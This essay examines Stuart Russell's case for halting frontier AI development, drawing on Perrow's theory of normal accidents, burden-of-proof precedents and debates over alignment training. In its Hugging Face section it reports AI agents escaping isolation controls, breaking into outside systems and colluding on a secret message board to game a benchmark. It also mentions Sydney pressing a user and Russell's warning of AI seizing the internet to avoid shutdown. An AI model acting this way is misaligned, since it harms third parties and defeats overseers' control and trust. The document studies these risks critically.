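# Halting an intrinsically unsafe technology: Stuart Russell's argument and humanity's right to protect itself

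## The argument in outline

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. A few companies build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of the companies' heads have debated whether to slow or stop this work, because people might lose control of the systems. One of the best-known arguments for stopping comes from the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that developers must show that these systems are safe before going further, and that if they cannot do so with current methods, they must find other ways to build them.

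Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which is used at more than 1,500 universities according to NDTV. He has worked on AI for over forty years, and since the mid-2010s he has mainly studied how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

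### How developers train frontier AI

For most of the field's history, researchers broke intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and joined the parts together, and they could usually predict what a change to the design would do. Deep learning, which became the dominant method during the 2010s, instead trains a deep neural network. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, describes such a network as essentially a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Developers run the circuit on a vast body of data and make quintillions or more small adjustments to the parameters to improve the circuit's performance.

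A large language model learns from one task, predicting the next word of a text. After "happy", for instance, "birthday" is far more likely than "under". A model that looks back only one word produces text that hardly resembles English. The ChatGPT of 2023 looked back about 3,000 words. It had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on several hundred billion words.

Two more phases followed. In supervised fine-tuning, paid workers held thousands of conversations in which one of them played the machine, and the model learned from these to respond to a question with something that looks like an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, thousands of people ranked answers, and the model learned to produce the kinds of answer they ranked highly. This phase made racist remarks and help with biological weapons rarer but did not eliminate them.

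Developers have since gone well beyond that model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the systems of 2023 could not act in the world in any coherent way. He now worries about agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI.

Nobody writes down how the model is to reach its answers. Engineers can read all of its billions of parameters but cannot tell from them what principles the model works on, which is why Russell calls such systems black boxes. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to find out what happens inside them. In the meantime, developers depend largely on testing, which can miss a great deal. Russell's group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player and found that an average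 player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play.

### The premises

Russell has put forward the parts of his argument in testimony and interviews between 2023 and 2026. In order, they are:

1. A technology that could end humanity or strip it of power may proceed only if its developers show, to a very high standard, that it is safe.
2. Developers on the present path cannot show that their systems meet that standard.
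3. This failure is a reason to change the path, and no reason to drop the standard.
4. Humanity is entitled to enforce the standard.

Therefore development along this path should halt until developers meet the standard.

The first premise extends the familiar rule that makers must show their products are safe before selling or operating them. Russell told the Senate that this rule applies to aircraft, medicines, nuclear plants and sandwiches. The standard for AI is so high because the possible loss is so large. In February 2026, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, Sinha asked Russell why he wanted a moratorium. Russell asked in reply whether people would tolerate a failure probability of one in a million, or one in a trillion, if the alternative is extinction. He did not choose between the two figures, but both are far below the estimates of 10 to 50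 per cent that he attributes to the heads of AI companies in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. Even 10 per cent is a hundred thousand times one in a million.

Russell has stated the second premise with growing confidence. In 2023 he considered it likely that further progress towards general-purpose AI would bring unacceptable risk with the safety methods of the time. By February 2026 he was saying that systems built the way companies now build them are "never going to be safe", partly because models that learn to imitate people may pick up human aims such as survival. The argument does not need so strong a claim. Russell also told Sinha that, since nobody understands how the systems work, the only thing anyone could prove about them is that they are unsafe. If that is right, developers cannot meet the standard even if some of their systems are harmless.

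Russell's third premise answers an objection that companies may raise, that a rule nobody can satisfy is a bad rule. In his Senate testimony he said that providers must show that their systems meet the criteria, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." Regulators would not excuse an airline from inspection because its aircraft could not pass. He also insisted that AI "is not a single technology", so a halt on large neural networks trained on human text would leave developers free to look for designs whose safety they could demonstrate.

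In his interviews, Russell presents the fourth premise mostly as a protest. He says he has heard companies take the position that if they cannot work out how to comply, the human race is "not allowed to protect" itself. He names no company, so his claim is hard to check, and finding the position outrageous does not establish that humanity has a right to protect itself. The premise is still necessary, because someone could accept the first three, agree that developers ought to stop, and still deny that any government or group of governments may force them to.

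Russell also forecasts that in the long run people will not use unsafe AI, just as they would not board unsafe aeroplanes. None of his argument's premises depends on this forecast. Even if customers went on buying dangerous systems for decades, developers would still owe the public a demonstration of safety. The forecast also does not guarantee that people will stop using unsafe AI in time. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell warned in November 2026 that AI systems might take over the internet to avoid a shutdown, and that people would then have to wreck much of the world economy to get rid of them.

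### Halt, pause, ban, slowdown and licensing

A halt lasts until developers meet a stated safety condition, however long that takes. A pause lasts for a limited time, and work then resumes whether or not anything has become safer. A ban is indefinite and ends only if lawmakers repeal it. In a slowdown, companies keep working but take longer over each step. Licensing is a standing rule that nobody may build or sell a system without a permit, which a regulator grants to those who meet the criteria.

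Licensing becomes a halt in practice when no applicant can qualify. In 2023 Russell asked the Senate to require licences for AI providers and a register of hardware, software and possibly large training runs. He thought this a modest burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits to open. But if his second premise is true and a licence depends on proof of safety, no company on the present path would get one.

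The moratorium he described to Sinha is also a halt, although he said that it "could be a very short" one. A company could go ahead as soon as it developed safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches or exceeds people in every relevant ability), but the moratorium would never end if nobody managed to do so.

In September 2026, NDTV asked Russell about Amodei's proposal to slow the pace of AI. He compared a slowdown to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour rather than 60. He wanted a barrier across the track instead, which a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties. He added that Amodei's essay was really asking for this too, which is a generous reading. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety, but he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training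 or technical progress".

It is less clear at what stage of development Russell's barrier should apply. Manufacturers of aeroplanes and medicines, his two comparisons, must pass their test before they sell the product, but after they have built it and tried it out. In the same interview he spoke first of conditions for releasing an AI system and later of guarantees that nobody can build an uncontrollable one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so a check at the point of release would have come too late. To cover dangers of that kind, the barrier would have to apply before training, or at least before a company uses a new model internally.

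### The main public calls, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners and journalists often use these words loosely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports on a statement that Russell signed, but Russell himself said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The list below counts it as a halt because the signers named conditions for lifting the prohibition.

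- March 2023, "Pause Giant AI Experiments": a pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The first 1,100 or so signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives a later count of 31,810. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw existing products. Russell signed. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, he says that the purpose was to let regulation catch up.

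- October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*: a halt, limited to superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability in practically every kind of mental work. The signers want a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and also strong public support. The second condition goes beyond safety, so the public could keep the prohibition in place even after scientists were satisfied. Russell signed along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

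- July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier": neither a halt nor an immediate slowdown. Employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as the text in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, puts it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counts 1,134 signers on the first day, Amodei among them. A day later Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number above 1,200.

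- September 2026, two calls for a slower pace. Early in the month the lead authors of three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to pace development together, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei then published "We Must Pace the Frontier" under his own name. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with him that the frontier needs pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

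- November 2026, several calls to stop. About 150 protesters outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco demanded a treaty between the United States and China against superintelligence, as enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* describes. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asked frontier developers to stop work on self-improving AI until they have clear evidence of safety, which is a halt in the full sense. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training at a New York Times DealBook panel, which Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, covered. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

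- 30 November 2026, Amodei's second essay: a slowdown, with a power to stop in reserve. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he wants the US government to have authority to halt development temporarily. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use their latest models to train new ones. On the same day Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

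Amodei's most direct answer to calls for a halt is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that he believes developers can build AI safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He therefore accepts something close to Russell's third premise but rejects the second. Russell would have every developer stop until it has shown that it can build AI safely, so his rule, unlike Amodei's, would halt training while the question remains unsettled.

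Amodei says his confidence rests on careful training, better ways of looking inside models, and developers who hold a model back when something looks wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts more than argues that these measures will be enough. In thezvi's view, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but even the best safety practice Anthropic aims for is "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

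## What makes a technology path intrinsically unsafe

A technology path is one way of building a machine for a given purpose. Airships and aeroplanes are two paths to human flight. A path is intrinsically unsafe if the way it works creates a danger that added safeguards cannot reduce to an acceptable level. Russell says that training large language models on human text is such a path. This is a stronger claim than that today's models misbehave, and it requires different evidence.

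### Four claims about safety

People who call a technology unsafe may mean any of four things:

- It has caused harm. The accident record is enough to settle this.
- It is not yet safe. Its present products carry more risk than people should accept, though better engineering may cure that.
- Nobody can show that it is safe. The products may in fact be harmless, but their makers have no way of establishing this.
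- Nobody can make it safe. The risk stays too high whatever safeguards the makers add.

Calling a technology intrinsically unsafe means claiming that nobody can make it safe. The other three claims can all be temporarily true of a technology that engineers later make safe. Early airliners, for example, crashed often, and their designers could not have proved much about them. But a clean record may be very weak evidence of safety, because a machine capable of ending humanity might harm no one before doing so.

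A system can be safe without anyone having shown that it is. In the discussion of *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an Alignment Forum essay, a reader imagines a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard. If the standard had never existed, the same rod would make the car just as safe, but fitting it would be foolish because nobody would know what load it could bear.

Russell's case for a halt requires only that developers cannot yet show their systems to be safe, since the halt would end once they could. His call for a change of path also requires that such a proof be out of reach, or further off than a safer kind of system. Developers who expected a proof next year could sensibly keep their designs and wait for it. Russell also believes that nobody can ever make the present path safe, but a government could accept his argument for a halt without sharing that belief.

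### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory of technologies that are dangerous because of their structure comes from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow. He published it in *Normal Accidents: Living with High-Risk Technologies* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania.

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia article, begins with the observation that every part of a system can fail, including the design, the equipment, the procedures and the operators. Designers therefore add alarms, buffers and backups. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, combine in a way that no designer foresaw and defeat these safeguards. Perrow calls the result a system accident. He thinks such accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties:

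- Interactive complexity. Parts that do not follow one another in the production process still affect each other, because they sit close together, share components or form feedback loops. Operators often have to work out what is happening from indirect readings.
- Tight coupling. Each step follows the one before it quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it.

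A dam is tightly coupled, but it is simple enough to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls its accidents "normal" because they are an unavoidable part of the system, even if rare.

Ohio University's *Book Review* retells how this happened at Three Mile Island. Two cooling pumps stopped, probably because some water, perhaps a cup, had leaked from seals and set off a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed this. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise it was still open.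 A third of the reactor's cooling water drained out over 140 minutes, and over half of the core melted. All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. According to Perrow, operators could easily have handled any of them alone.

Some of the danger of nuclear power comes from the physics of fission. Fission products keep decaying after a shutdown, on essentially the same timetable in every power reactor, so operators must remove a great deal of heat for days. Designers can manage this hazard but cannot eliminate it. The same is true of some hazard in most useful machines, so this alone does not make nuclear power intrinsically unsafe. A technology is intrinsically unsafe only if the safeguards around such a hazard are also bound to fall short.

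Perrow thinks they are, and the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s review of *Normal Accidents* (1985) sets out his reasons. A backup device may itself fail, or the accident may be too big for it. Designers can prepare only for failures they have foreseen. Tight coupling also requires central control, because one operator's improvisation can upset everything else, while complexity requires operators who are free to act on what they see. Perrow saw no way to meet both requirements without changing the system.

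He did not conclude that people should give up every such system. He sorted technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by the cost of the alternatives:

- Abandon: nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which could kill very many people and which he thought society could cheaply do without.
- Restrict: some marine transport and DNA research, where the dangers are large but so are the benefits, or the alternatives cost more.
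- Tolerate and improve: chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road safety.

Perrow puts chemical plants in his most lenient group even though he considers them prone to system accidents. Whether to stop using an inherently accident-prone technology therefore also depends on how bad the worst accident would be, who would suffer it and what people would use instead. Perrow gives particular weight to bystanders and future generations, who often know little about the risks they bear and get less in return.

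Perrow also made two concessions that limit how much anyone can build on the theory. First, he accepted that most systems that were once complex and tightly coupled have become less so. Air traffic controllers, for example, loosened their system somewhat with separation rules and narrow routes, and he allowed that engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable too. In his view, then, the danger came from a system's design, and a better design could remove it. Second, he acknowledged that the great disasters in the years after his book, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not system accidents.

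### Nuclear power as a test of the theory

In 1984 Perrow attributed the small number of reactor disasters to the industry's youth. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 with reactors of that size. He expected worse accidents, and they happened at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) repeated that such accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, whatever people do to prevent them.

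Nuclear power has nevertheless killed very few people per unit of electricity. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
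| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure of 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour is based on assumed tolls of 433 from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. The Chernobyl toll is disputed. The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 people might die, and some reports at the time went as high as 60,000, though a United Nations scientific committee later concluded that the general public had received very little radiation. Even the highest estimate would not change the ranking much. The assumed tolls and the rate imply that reactors had produced roughly 90,000 terawatt-hours, so 60,000 deaths from Chernobyl would raise the rate to about 0.7, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

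These numbers are strong evidence against Perrow's advice to abandon nuclear power. He was right that serious accidents would happen, but coal was killing far more people in normal operation. He proposed "safe coal-fired plants" as one alternative and left ordinary pollution out of his count of victims, which the Columbia review called a rather serious weakness in 1985.

Perrow would have objected to the use of averages. His book discusses research in which experts and members of the public rated thirty activities. The two groups agreed on which were dreaded, unfamiliar or potentially catastrophic, but not on which were riskiest overall. The experts seemed to judge by the number of deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. Hydropower's record partly supports the public. Almost all of its deaths come from the 1975 failure of China's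 Banqiao dam, which killed about 171,000 people, so the record up to 1974 would not have shown most of the danger. Without that failure, hydropower's death rate would be 0.04, the same as for wind.

Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that keeping an inherently accident-prone technology can be wise, but it is much weaker evidence when the technology's worst accident would kill everyone.

Frontier AI has some of the features Perrow described. Its developers only partly understand what happens inside their models and must infer it from indirect signs, and AI agents act faster than people can follow. But the accidents Perrow described come from failures that no person or system was pursuing. Russell is mainly concerned with systems that pursue the wrong goal effectively, which he calls "a combination of misalignment and competence". Such a system could search for gaps in its containment,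 which even a badly designed reactor does not do.

### Russell's imitation argument

At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell said that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe", as Mint (2026) reports. He was criticising companies that build capable systems first and try to add safety later, and he said that no amount of papering over the problem would fix it. He had given his reasons in his 2023 testimony to the Senate and in a talk the following year, Russell (2024), *AI: What If We Succeed?*. They run as follows:

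1. A language model learns by imitation. Every word a person writes is a choice, and training adjusts the model until it makes similar choices.
2. People choose their words to reach goals, such as winning an argument, gaining high office or persuading someone to marry them. A system that imitates them is likely to acquire something like those goals.
3. The system will pursue the goals on its own account. A machine that helps a lonely person find a spouse is useful, but one that wants a spouse is not.
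4. Nobody can find out which goals a model has acquired, because nobody understands its internal workings well enough.
5. Further training makes bad behaviour rarer, but developers still cannot say with high confidence that a model will never behave dangerously.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Russell defends it with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. The simplest way for a network to predict what people write may be to reproduce the process behind the writing, including the writers' goals. He compares goals to languages. Just as a model trained on English and French learns to keep the two apart, it may learn separate "modes" for persuading, selling and courting, which are then activated by something in the conversation.

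His main example is Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. In a conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it told him at great length that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, but it kept returning to romance. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts.

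Sydney's words are weak evidence that it had a goal in the full sense. A model could produce the same words by continuing a familiar kind of story, without working towards any result. Russell told the Senate that the goals a model acquires need not be consistent, so it might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. A goal that lasts for one conversation can do some damage, but people would lose control only to a system whose aims persist and shape what it does across many tasks. Imitation alone does not obviously produce such a system. Since 2023, developers have narrowed the gap between Sydney and such a system by building agents that work on long tasks with little supervision.

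A critic could also point out that people's writing expresses scruples as well as ambitions, so models that absorb the wish for power may also absorb honesty and kindness. Russell told the Senate that almost any personal goal would be a problem in a machine, even an ordinary one such as getting rich. He could add that developers cannot tell which of the absorbed traits would determine a model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation. That answers the critic well if the question is whether anyone can show the model to be safe, but less well if Russell has to show that it is dangerous.

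Russell has become more confident in the second step without presenting much new evidence for it. In 2023 he told the Senate that language models "may be forming their own objectives". In a talk a year later he said that "you're going to get goals inside the large language models", but he cited no new experiment and relied on Occam's razor and the example of chatbots that propose marriage.

The way developers train models has also changed since Russell first made the argument. In 2024 he contrasted language models, which imitate people, with systems that pursue a fixed objective. He calls the danger of fixed objectives the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Developers have since combined the two approaches by taking a model trained on text and rewarding it when it reaches a result they can check. In July 2026, Gardels summarised Russell's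 view in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, writing that these models seek their objective relentlessly and do whatever is necessary to reach it. The present path thus has two possible sources of unwanted goals, human text and rewards for success, and a developer who dealt with the first would still have to deal with the second.

Hidden goals and imperfect training are good reasons to think that nobody can currently show these systems to be safe. To establish that nobody can make them safe, Russell would also need to show that no later training or safeguard could remove the goals or keep them in check. Here he relies largely on comparisons, including one in which the aviation industry gives up on engines and breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because, in tests, they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. Russell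 uses the story to argue that an industry which chooses such a technology has only itself to blame when it cannot satisfy the regulator. The story does not establish whether patient breeders could eventually produce a tame bird.

Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who sat on the same panel in New Delhi, took a milder view. She told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but that researchers must work to understand AI's vulnerabilities now or it would be too late. She evidently thinks AI is not yet safe but that this work could still help. Russell thinks people might coexist with advanced AI indefinitely, but only if developers design it to be safe from the beginning.

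### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The main driver was an unreleased research model comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were running under reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels.

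Their goal does not seem to have been to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were searching its datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks for such skills. OpenAI said they had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do.

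OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, found that the behaviour that led to the breach had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI concluded that its alignment work (its efforts to make models do what people intend) had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

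The incident proves that the present path has caused harm and that OpenAI's systems were not yet safe. It also gives some support to the claim that developers cannot show their systems to be safe, since a leading company tested its models for weeks without foreseeing what they would do. But OpenAI failed to act on warning signs, and a more careful company with the same models might have prevented the breach. In this respect the incident resembles Bhopal and Chernobyl, which Perrow considered avoidable and blamed on large mistakes by the people in charge.

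It is harder to draw any conclusion about an intrinsic danger. OpenAI was running the models with fewer safeguards than usual, so their behaviour says little about how well the best available safeguards work. The episode also doesn't fit the imitation argument well. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models were pursuing power, money or survival. They were trying to succeed in the test OpenAI had given them. The simpler explanation seems to be training that rewards success by any route, although a model could also have learned to cheat from the writing of people, who cheat in tests too. If training is the cause, the incident is closer to the King Midas problem than to Sydney.

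The cause of the misbehaviour determines what developers would have to give up to fix it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, wants independent investigators to ask after such incidents whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, developers could change those runs and keep the rest of their methods. If the misbehaviour came from rewarding success in general, developers would have to give up much more, because companies now rely on that kind of training to make models reason.

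The outside investigation was too narrow to settle the question. METR and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had cooperated on a secret message board. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had emerged in May, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of how it began.

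### Whether safety is a property of a model

A defender of the present path could blame the July breach on the test environment and its weakened safeguards rather than on the models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a general argument of this kind in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They hold that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it, and that, with a few exceptions, the question of whether a model is safe is meaningful only once a context is specified. If they are right, it may make no sense to call a method of training models intrinsically unsafe.

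One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be ordinary, since the harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Biological weapons raise a similar difficulty, since most questions a would-be terrorist might ask are about biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would put most defences outside the model, for instance in the software that scans incoming email.

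Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for misuse, which they say is the primary subject of their essay. They say the reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers did not intend. Russell's main worry involves no misuse, and neither did the July breach, where nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and objects mainly to blanket statements that rule out one or the other.

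The objection is right that safety depends partly on context, but some hazards are present in every context. A nuclear plant's safety depends on its containment building, its staff and its distance from the nearest city. Yet every power reactor produces heat from decaying fission products, wherever engineers build it. Similarly, if a model is disposed to reach its objective by any available route, it keeps that disposition in each new setting, and the setting determines how much damage the model can do.

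It therefore makes more sense to assess a whole path, including the safeguards developers can place around their models, than a model alone. Russell's charge then becomes that no such safeguard would hold a system much more capable than the people who designed the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor's favoured defences do little to answer this, because they are aimed at human attackers who use a model as a tool. In July the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, which were also a defence outside the model. One failure of a weakened arrangement does not prove that a strong one would fail. Still, anyone who relies on outside defences for safety needs some evidence that they will hold as the models improve.

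### Whether alignment training works

Developers also try to change how models tend to behave. Russell accepts that they have had some success, but he calls their methods "highly porous". A falling rate of misbehaviour is evidence that the path can be made safe, especially if the rate keeps falling as models become more capable, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can show the path is safe.

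Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model with a true failure rate of *p* takes *n* independent tests, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean tests, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the model fails less than about three times in a thousand. Ohio University makes a similar point about the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003. Insulation had struck several earlier shuttles without destroying them, but this showed only that a shuttle would probably survive such a strike more than four times in five.

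The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will meet later. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Reed, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave an example of what can happen when they do not. Around 2022, a DeepMind team trained a model called Sparrow mostly to answer factual questions, and it became fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, this improvement did not carry over. Sparrow still answered factual questions without racism, but it was quite willing to write horribly racist poems.

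Defenders of the present path can take some comfort from the same story. Irving says that developers who meet such a problem change the data or the training method, which is how engineers normally make progress, and he grants that models generalise better as they improve. But a racist poem harms few people, and a developer can read it and start again. Irving points out that developers can also try again when a model turns out too weak, while a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible.

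Irving's own position lies between Russell's and that of the companies. He describes the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as different mixtures of the same three methods: training a model to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models during training, and monitoring what the models do. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. All the evidence so far comes from models that fall short of people in important respects, and he expects what he calls a "phase shift" when models become more capable than their supervisors.

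Irving and Amodei already disagreed about this when they worked at OpenAI in about 2018. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought a developer could train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, and the good behaviour would carry over. Irving was less confident, and the question could not have been settled since, because nobody has yet trained a superintelligent model. Of the four claims, he agrees with Russell that developers cannot now show that their path leads to safe superintelligence, but not that they can never make it safe. He still wants governments to slow AI development now, so a person can reach a policy close to Russell's without accepting Russell's strongest premise.

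Irving also gives a reason to think people could build a safe system from parts they do not fully trust. Lyndon Johnson gained great power as majority leader of the US Senate partly by calling votes when enough of his opponents had stepped out of the chamber for him to win. Irving suggests that an equally skilled opponent would have told everyone about the trick, and the Senate could then have changed the rule. Developers might likewise set models to expose each other's misconduct.

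The July incident is a reason for caution about this idea, because the agents used their secret message board to cooperate in the attack. Similar models may not make good rivals. But OpenAI had not assigned those agents to police one another, so the incident does not show how well a scheme designed for that would work.

Resolution, a research organisation that Irving co-founded, plans to study such questions with mathematics and small experiments. It hopes to learn which training methods would still work above human level, and Irving says a negative result would also be useful. A demonstration that a whole family of methods faces an obstacle nobody can remove would come close to proving a path intrinsically unsafe. Russell's imitation argument is about what a network is likely to learn and is not such a demonstration.

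## Who must prove safety, and how safe is safe enough

No one has yet shown whether developers can make large neural networks safe. Until someone does, whether companies may go on building and releasing them depends on who bears the burden of proof. A system that nobody can prove safe or unsafe stays off the market if the developer must prove it safe, but goes on sale if the government must prove it unsafe.

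The history of asbestos shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to justify any restriction on a chemical already in use. It banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, after ten years of work. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder rules would be inadequate. The European Union's 2006 chemicals law, REACH, reverses the burden. Under its "no data, no market" rule, manufacturers must supply safety data before they sell a substance.

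Russell wants the European arrangement for AI, with no exception for developers who cannot meet it. If they cannot, he told the Senate, "so be it". He defended this rule mainly by precedent, but there are also good reasons for it. The developer chose the design, knows most about it and collects the profit, while much of the risk falls on other people.

In 2026 the US government was still intervening after release. Gilman writes in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after launch because it had shown alarming hacking abilities in tests. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House and the companies had quietly begun to discuss a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone sells it.

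### The giant passenger birds

Companies may object that they cannot satisfy such a rule. Russell answers with a story about giant birds, bred to carry passengers, that eat them or drop them in the ocean. In his 2024 talk, investors pour money into the birds because the Wright brothers' small petrol-driven machine looks clearly inferior. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refuses to certify the birds, the breeders lobby Congress, get rid of the rules and carry on, and the public suffers. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises a January 2026 version in which the breeders also say that they don't know how the birds work and that they disclaim liability.

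The FAA holds birds to the same safety standard as aeroplanes, so the breeders' failure to meet it is due to the birds and is not evidence that the standard is unreasonable.

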